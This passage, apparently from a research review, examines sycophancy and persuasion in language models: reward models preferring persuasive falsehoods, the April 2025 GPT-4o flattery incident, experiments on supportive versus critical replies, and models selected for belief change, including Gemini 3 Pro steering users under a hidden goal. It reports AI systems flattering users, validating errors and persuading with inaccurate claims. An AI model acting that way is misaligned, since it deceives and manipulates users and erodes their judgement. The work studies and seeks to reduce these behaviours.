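Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct comparison, using 266 common misconceptions such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, they had a model write a persuasive paragraph supporting it and a paragraph refuting it. They also wrote bare corrections, such as "I don't think that's right."

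The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the falsehood came with an argument and the correction had no explanation. When the truthful answer explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher than the falsehood. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

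Sharma and colleagues then had five crowdworkers compare each correction that came with an explanation against the corresponding falsehood, for 1,330 choices in total. The crowdworkers chose the truthful answer more often than not, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The paper gives the exact shares only in a chart.

The test favored the falsehoods over the corrections. The researchers told the crowdworkers not to look anything up, and they picked each falsehood as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts but did not select the corrections this way. Some of the supposed falsehoods are also debatable. The hardest group includes "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", which a well-informed rater might accept.

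The crowdworkers had not expressed the misconceptions, so this mainly tested whether a well-argued falsehood can be preferred to a correction. Users who held the misconception might choose the falsehood more often, because it would also match what they already believed.

### Training can reduce one kind and increase another

Even if a reward model scores agreement highly, selecting answers with it does not necessarily make every kind of sycophancy worse. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As the number of draws increased, the selected answers agreed less with users' factual errors and repeated wrong poets' names less often.

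The researchers placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation and had the same reward model score the answers again. Choosing answers by these new scores consistently produced less sycophancy, so the reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores showed.

In a harder test, the researchers told a model to defend misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal selector, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, still returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time because none of the 4,096 was truthful. Claude 2's reward model returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, so it failed to pick a truthful answer in roughly two-thirds of the cases where one existed. Those truthful answers came from a model instructed to deceive, so they may have been poor in other ways.

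During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Another Anthropic model, with 52 billion parameters, was trained by reinforcement learning with a different reward model. It gave more biased feedback and agreed with wrong answers more often, but its repetition of users' mistakes showed no clear trend. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too. These mixed results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorems, in which the direction of change depends on the starting model's answers as well as the reward.

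### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

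The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's second account, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, since it can favour agreeable answers.

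OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can combine badly. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.2 points for a sycophantic answer and thumbs ratings, at full weight, would add 0.4. Adding the thumbs ratings at a weight of 0.4 leaves a penalty of 0.04. Halving the primary reward, without the thumbs ratings, leaves a penalty of 0.10. Doing both gives a bonus of 0.06, so training starts to favour sycophancy.

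Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but their checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well.

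Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

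The accounts do not establish that thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, the weights of the rewards, or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. The favourable trial is weak evidence that users wanted flattery, because the same update might have improved the model in other ways.

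The two accounts also describe the thumbs ratings differently. The first presents them as part of how OpenAI ordinarily teaches its models, while the second says this update added a reward based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, read the second account as saying that the ratings were being used as an additional reward for the first time. In a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

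### How people rate a model that takes their side

OpenAI's trial tested the update as a whole, so it couldn't isolate the effect of agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied only the model's stance, using personal conflicts instead of factual questions. In their first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the person in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. GPT-4o wrote the supportive replies, then rewrote them in the same style to reach the opposite verdict.

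In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. In both experiments, participants then rated the model they had seen.

| Rating, supportive model compared with critical model | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
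| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality and integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Agreement therefore made the model seem both more competent and more sincere, the two parts of credibility. Participants called the supportive model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. They apparently did not recognise that it was taking their side, and none of them saw both versions to compare.

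In the live chat, participants with the supportive model rated its replies moderately higher than participants with the critical model did, by about 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The uncertainty in that estimate implies that a randomly chosen participant with the supportive model would give a higher rating than one with the critical model about 59% of the time. This calculation assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve and counts ties as half. A direct choice between the two replies might give a different result, because users would see that the model could have disagreed.

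The comparison also exaggerates how much lower an ordinary honest assistant's ratings would be. The critical model in the live chat had instructions to find the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. A more balanced adviser, which might say that the user had a point but handled the conversation badly, could well receive better ratings than either model.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), under the same title in *Science*, added an experiment with 801 people. They told half that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. The label did not significantly change how much the reply affected participants' judgement of the conflict. Supportive replies made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. This effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. A warm, informal style did not significantly change these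 effects either, so making a flattering model sound more neutral would probably not protect users.

There is also evidence that people dislike uncritical support. In Community Alignment, raters tended to prefer the less validating answer when users made unsupported claims about themselves (a gap of −7.7 points). Shapira and colleagues cite research by Carro, Sun and Wang, and others for the view that systems seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge mistaken premises. The trial of GPT-4o had gone well, but within two days of the full release, OpenAI concluded from user feedback and other signals that the model's behaviour was unacceptable.

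These findings may be compatible if people like support when they think it is an honest opinion, but discount it once they recognise it as flattery. An immediate rating would then mostly capture their reactions before they noticed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making sycophancy visible might change users' preferences, but their experiments did not test this.

### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

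A test for sycophancy needs a standard for when agreement is wrong. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit users' verdicts as that standard. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer to be at fault, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The researchers tested the models, which included GPT-5 and older models such as GPT-4o, between March and August 2025. The result depends on treating Reddit's most popular comment as the right answer, and on making models give a verdict with no explanation, which leaves no room for a balanced reply.

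SycoDrift, a benchmark by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, contains 3,298 messages from invented users. The users make claims about facts, morals, themselves, their work and the nature of AI, and each message includes pressure such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. The grader rates each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It separately flags any answer that fails to challenge a claim needing correction, so an answer that politely ignores the error can count as sycophantic.

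SycoDrift's language-model grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 answers, and matched experts on 93% of a further 99. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, LLM judges chose sycophantic answers more often than people did, but SycoDrift's grader has a more limited task. It receives reference information about each claim and does not have to decide which answer is better. The benchmark's labels for types of pressure are less reliable. When two other models checked a sample of 210 messages, they agreed that the intended tactic was dominant in only 23% of them, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which tactic works best.

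SycoDrift found that adding a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A previous conversation also increased it, even one with a different invented user, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. In 2025, OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. SycoDrift provides some evidence of one, but it gives every model the same prepared context and one message, so it doesn't show how agreement builds up when a model responds to its own earlier flattery.

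These scores describe finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training made the models sycophantic. Neither can the checks that OpenAI added after the GPT-4o update, which test a candidate model before release. OpenAI describes its safety tests for major launches in documents called system cards. Sycophancy scores from different laboratories' system cards would be comparable only if the laboratories used the same prompts, grader and definition of inappropriate agreement.

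Tests during training can provide more evidence about cause. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy repeatedly during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found that some of it was there from the start. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used training to test whether an LLM judge's instructions can cause sycophancy even without new human ratings. They searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value.

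After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed ones. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The 2.95-point difference is modest, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce such an effect. But a developer might well include supportiveness and empathy in a rubric, and a judge can reward them by giving high scores to agreement. A laboratory that stopped using thumbs ratings could therefore still train its model to tell users they are right.

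## What happens when models are selected for persuasiveness

A persuasion score measures how far a conversation changed what people believe, whereas a preference rating records how good an answer seemed to someone. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they talk with a model that argues for it, then compare them with a control group that had no such conversation. If agreement starts at about 50 out of 100 in both groups and ends at 62 for those who talked with the model and 51 for the control group, the persuasion score is 11 percentage points.

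People can raise a model's persuasion score without liking the model or noticing that it changed their minds. Researchers can also select a model's replies for how much they change people's beliefs, much as developers select answers for raters' approval, and then check the facts in the selected replies.

### What each measure can show

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both belief change and argument ratings in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed. The model argued for the theory with some participants, whose belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and against it with others, whose belief fell by 12.1 points. It was about equally persuasive in both directions,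 but participants rated its arguments for the theories higher than its arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84).

Two AIs can therefore be equally persuasive and still get different ratings. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for one was also partly agreeing with them. The difference in ratings is less certain than the changes in belief. It appeared again in the second experiment, but in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the AI that argued against the theories got higher ratings. That result conflicts with the paper's abstract.

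People can also give a modest rating to an adviser who strongly influences them. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, participants seemed to have reservations about a confident adviser but still followed the advice closely.

A change in belief also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support various causes, partly by signing real petitions. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type. A combination's effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Telling a model to provide information nearly tripled its effect on support compared with other instructions, but did not increase signing. With only 15 combinations, the researchers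 could have missed a moderate correlation.

Neither measure shows whether the model was right. Most political statements have no agreed correct answer, so someone who changes their mind has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers have to check the model's factual claims separately.

### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

The largest experiments of this kind come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They instructed each model to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as presenting many facts and pieces of evidence, telling stories, or simply being as persuasive as possible. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o then extracted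 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100.

To select for persuasion, the researchers built a reward model that predicted belief change instead of approval. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict this change from the conversation so far, using 56,283 earlier conversations with GPT-4o in which they had measured how much each participant's beliefs changed. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted belief change, a method called best-of-N sampling.

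Selection added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that large companies had already trained for chat, the gain averaged only 0.63 points over two experiments, one of which showed no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' 12 candidate replies are rather similar, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. Shapira and colleagues' result about features that hardly vary in the starting model's answers is consistent with this explanation.

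The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this produced no significant gain in persuasion (0.26 points). Persuasive conversations presumably contain much that didn't make them persuasive, and a model that imitates them copies that too.

### More claims and less accuracy

Of the eight strategies, instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked best, changing beliefs by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.76, but with a very wide interval (0.05 to 0.99). The estimate of the slope is more precise, with each extra claim associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

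Because the strategies were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than a correlation in ordinary conversations. But telling a model to use evidence changes more than the number of claims it makes, and may also lead it to pick more relevant facts or drop appeals that irritate people.

The slope of 0.30 points per claim also fits the reward model's results poorly. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims in the open models' conversations would add about a third of a point, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. Unless claims persuade far more in those models than elsewhere, the reward model was mostly selecting for something other than the number of claims. Claims and persuasion did rise together under selection, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, but the rise in claims looks too small to explain the rise in persuasion.

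Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 for accuracy, the researchers' threshold for an accurate claim. The changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share.

| Change | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) told to use facts and evidence | 78% to 62% |
| GPT-4.5 told the same, second experiment | 70% to 56% |
| GPT-4.5 told the same, third experiment | 82% to 72% |
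| Reward model added to the open models | 2.2 points lower |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 4.9 points higher |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 12.5 points lower |

Selection by the reward model therefore lowered accuracy slightly, while the instruction to use facts lowered it a lot. A model that has to make 25 claims in a conversation instead of ten may run out of facts it can state accurately.

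The last row, which compares two versions of GPT-4o, is the most relevant to preference training. The two versions are thought to be the same size and differ in their post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than selection produced in any of the company models. OpenAI was presumably training a general assistant, so the gain may have been a by-product. But the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the comparison can't show that preference ratings were responsible.

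False claims could help persuade people, or they could just be more common when a model makes many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 405B to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. They also estimated the effect of inaccurate claims while holding the total number of claims fixed, and found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones, though the two may persuade equally well.

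In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would persuade most, the average effect was 15.9 points. The models made about 22 claims in each, and 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared models with people who persuade well. In the three experiments on attitudes, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models had instructions to use facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

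The human persuaders included 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time, and earned more when they persuaded more. The best could win £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

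| Persuader | Persuasion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human estimate was higher than the AI's average. In a fourth experiment, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

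When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared.

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to about 55 words per message and a debater's response time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much.

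Those ratings suggest how preference training could unintentionally make a model more persuasive. Raters who reward an answer for teaching them a lot may also be rewarding the large number of claims associated with persuasion. However, the participants rated a whole conversation and did not compare two answers.

The limits on the AI changed several things at once. In a typical conversation, it wrote about 350 words instead of about 1,900, it made fewer claims, and people had to wait for its replies. When the researchers analyzed word count and number of claims together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, but they had not varied the two independently.

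The coached debaters complicate the explanation further. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so they must have made between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length but was no more persuasive. If persuasion had risen with the number of claims at the same rate as it did between the two versions of the AI, the limited AI would have led the debaters by about three and a half points. The debaters were evidently doing something else well, perhaps choosing better claims or fitting them better to the person they were talking to.

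Confident wording does not explain the AI's success. The AI hedged less than the human persuaders, but it also used fewer words of emphasis and certainty, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

### Is claim density a surface cue?

The number of claims may work as a credibility cue. A reader who sees a long list of facts would conclude that the writer knows the subject and give little thought to the facts themselves. Another possible explanation is that readers consider each claim and take it at face value, because they can't check it and most claims they meet are true. Twelve pieces of evidence would then persuade more than four because each piece adds support.

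Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05.

These results don't prove that people respond to a surface cue, because someone who weighs each claim carefully but can't check any of them will also give true and false claims equal weight. The researchers say they can't distinguish between the explanations with their data, and they add another, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person.

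Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In one experiment, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points. In the next, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the effect dropped to about 4.6 points, though the number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory, but even when it argued for the theory, the effect was only 64% as large as before. The claim counts are averages over conversations for and against the theories, so the counts for conversations supporting them may have differed more between the two experiments.

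This result also suggests that falsehoods help when few true facts support a position. Someone arguing about housing policy can find true facts for either side, but someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has few good ones and can use invented evidence instead. People can respond to what a claim would mean if it were true without being able to tell whether it is true.

How reasonable that response is depends on who is speaking. Suppose a person with an hour to prepare can find a dozen facts for a good proposal but only four for a bad one. The length of the list is then fair evidence of the proposal's quality. A model can write 37 claims for whichever side it is instructed to defend, so the length of its list is almost no evidence of which side is right. Readers who judge the model's list as they would a person's will give it too much weight. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI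 Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, which suggests that people adjust when they know the speaker's purpose, though a warning might also just make people dislike the chatbot.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying the number of claims independently of their relevance. For example, participants could rate how likely it is that Mercury is the hottest planet, which is false. One group would first read two relevant facts, that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun and that its day side reaches 430 °C. A second group would read the same two facts plus several true but irrelevant ones, such as that Mercury has no moons and orbits the Sun in 88 days. A third would read the two relevant facts plus neutral padding as long as the irrelevant facts. If the irrelevant facts raised belief more than the padding did, readers would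 be using the number of claims as a cue.

That still would not make the readers unreasonable, because someone who knows a lot about Mercury is more likely to be right about its temperature. So the researchers should also tell half the readers that a coin toss decided which planet the writer had to defend, and that the writer could have listed as many facts for the other side. A careful reader would then ignore the length of the list and consider only the facts that bear on the question. Readers who were still persuaded by the irrelevant facts would be showing a bias.

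Hackenburg and colleagues cite an older experiment similar to the first part of this design. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. The number of arguments mattered more to students the exam would not affect, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to students it would affect. Paid raters, who have little at stake, are probably more like the unaffected students. If so, claim density could work as a cue in preference ratings even if people weigh evidence more carefully when the answer matters to them. The positive coefficient for irrelevant citations in Search Arena would fit this, though it has other possible explanations.

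Models seem to be making more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the 2025 study's instructions on 60 of the same issues, and its chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason, but they did not run the two models side by side.

### How developers measure persuasion

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed measure of harmful manipulation from any developer. It added a threshold for such manipulation to its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and says it bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on its experiments with human participants.

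*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. The rest read cards slanted in one direction. The researchers then measured whether people's beliefs had moved towards the goal and whether they would act on those beliefs, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

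They also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. On policy questions, the model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the instructions to use the tactics made no significant difference.

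This is a good reason to measure belief change directly, as Akbulut and colleagues argue. Their list of tactics would also miss most of the cues that matter in preference ratings, such as confident wording, exact figures and a large number of claims. A model that persuaded people with 37 unverified claims could be scored as using none of the listed tactics. The belief measure would register the effect, but it wouldn't show whether the claims were true. A developer would also have to check facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

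The safety company Gray Swan runs a public tracker, separate from developers' own tests, that includes manipulative "dark patterns" among its 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Benchmarking a model's behaviour is cheaper than running an experiment on thousands of people, but it can't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

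All of these tests take place after training. A developer could also measure belief change during training, and either reward it or treat it as a warning that the model is becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study of expert persuaders, does not allow the researchers to share most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person's beliefs changed could be used to train more persuasive models.

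## Attempts to remove the reward for surface cues

Developers can try to counter surface cues when people rate answers, when they turn those ratings into training data, when they build the reward model, and when they train the language model. A later step can bring back a cue that an earlier one removed, so the best evidence that a remedy works is how the trained model answers.

### More time, sources and expertise for raters

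The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people far more time and let them search the web. In the second of their two studies, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and made a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

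The freelancers were right 73–74% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve on trusting the model. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A rater who looks up "Mercury, which reaches 430 °C" could make the same mistake, because that temperature is correct.

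The evidence easiest to find online may also have sometimes pointed to the wrong option. Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may hold back good researchers, but ten people are too few to show it.

The last 39 freelancers earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research.

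Expertise should help when raters have information the model lacks. Neuroscientists were not fooled by irrelevant remarks about the brain, and expert raters noticed mismatched references. Freelancers who reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not do significantly better, but a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of expertise. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and others (2022), in which people chatting with a model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests many people did well by answering the questions they could and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models become able to answer more of the questions their raters can.

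### Help from another model

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly one of each person's four questions wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both options.

Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more during the task. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Reading both arguments also made people less sure of the model's correct answers, so their probability estimates were less accurate overall.

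Of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, participants answered 72 correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. This would be harder with a model that defended its mistakes consistently.

In the second study, half of the freelancers received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check GPT-4's answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and among the first 67 participants, those who received it did slightly worse (72% compared with 74%). Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert.

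In earlier, more encouraging experiments, people judged more accurately after reading a debate between two models than after hearing from one adviser. But the adviser argued for the wrong side half the time, so someone who always agreed with it would score only 50%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which such help had made human judges more accurate than they were after reading the answer a leading model had chosen.

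People in these studies judged which option was true, not which of two answers they preferred. A rater comparing two conflicting answers already sees a case for each side, so showing both arguments would add less.

### Asking about truth separately

Asking raters to judge truth before quality can make errors count for more, but only if the raters find them. It seemed to have this effect on Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Asking about truth separately also lets developers give that question to people with sources and time, while ordinary raters judge clarity and tone.

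Developers can train a separate reward model for each quality of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and others (2023) that used separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Giving relevance more weight made the answers shorter and lowered the other two scores. The separate scores made this trade-off visible, though they didn't prevent it. A single overall score could have hidden it.

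### Strain on raters

Hiring more raters averages out individual mistakes but not a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer replies that comfort and validate the user. If stressed raters supply a fraction f of the ratings, and stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall chance that raters choose it rises by f × δ.

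For example, if strained raters supply 20% of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, its share of choices rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this equals a bonus of 0.12 points. At an optimisation strength of 10, ideal training would multiply the odds of a comforting reply by about 3.3.

Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem, because raters under the same strain may agree with one another. Their shared conditions would also make the data less informative. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

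All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and the evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderators. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. To test it, researchers would need rating records that companies keep private.

Outsiders could test whether finished models give especially validating replies to people in distress but not to people asking neutral questions. But the authors recognise that the same pattern would appear if a company had deliberately made its model gentle with grieving users. Their predictions don't cover confident or technical wording. A company with time-stamped ratings could check whether raters choose the more confident of two equivalent answers more often late in a shift.

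### Changing the preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with jargon always lost, which made reward models choose jargon less often. Singhal and others (2024) instead balanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, balancing one dataset, WebGPT, cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had evidently learned little from that dataset except to favour longer answers.

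Liu and others (2025) instead mixed answers from different prompts into the training data. This can teach a reward model to reject a polished answer if it answers the wrong question. A language model trained on the resulting rewards gave shorter answers and won 52% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge and adjusts for length, up from 33% with the original rewards. But the reward model's own score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Off-topic examples also do little to stop a reward model from favoring a confident wrong answer that is on topic, such as "It is Mercury, without any doubt".

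### Correcting the reward model's scores

Developers can also adjust the scores directly. Leng and colleagues correct them for confidence, and Shapira and colleagues penalize agreement. For length, Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve that predicts an answer's score from its length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one.

Lamparth and colleagues retested this correction with five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-64 compares, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

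Subtracting a fitted length curve from the scores can wrongly penalize longer answers when different kinds of prompts get answers of different lengths. Suppose answers about recipes are long and score highly, while answers to simple factual questions are short and score poorly. A curve fitted to all of them will rise with length, even if length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Subtracting the curve then penalizes the longer of two answers to the same recipe question, although its length did not raise its score.

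On mathematics problems, the correction instead left all five reward models favouring longer answers. The share of correct answers among those chosen by one model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A method from *One Bias After Another* did better. It removes a pattern associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It improved AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models and never lowered mathematics accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped develop the method.

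### Rubrics and checkable rewards

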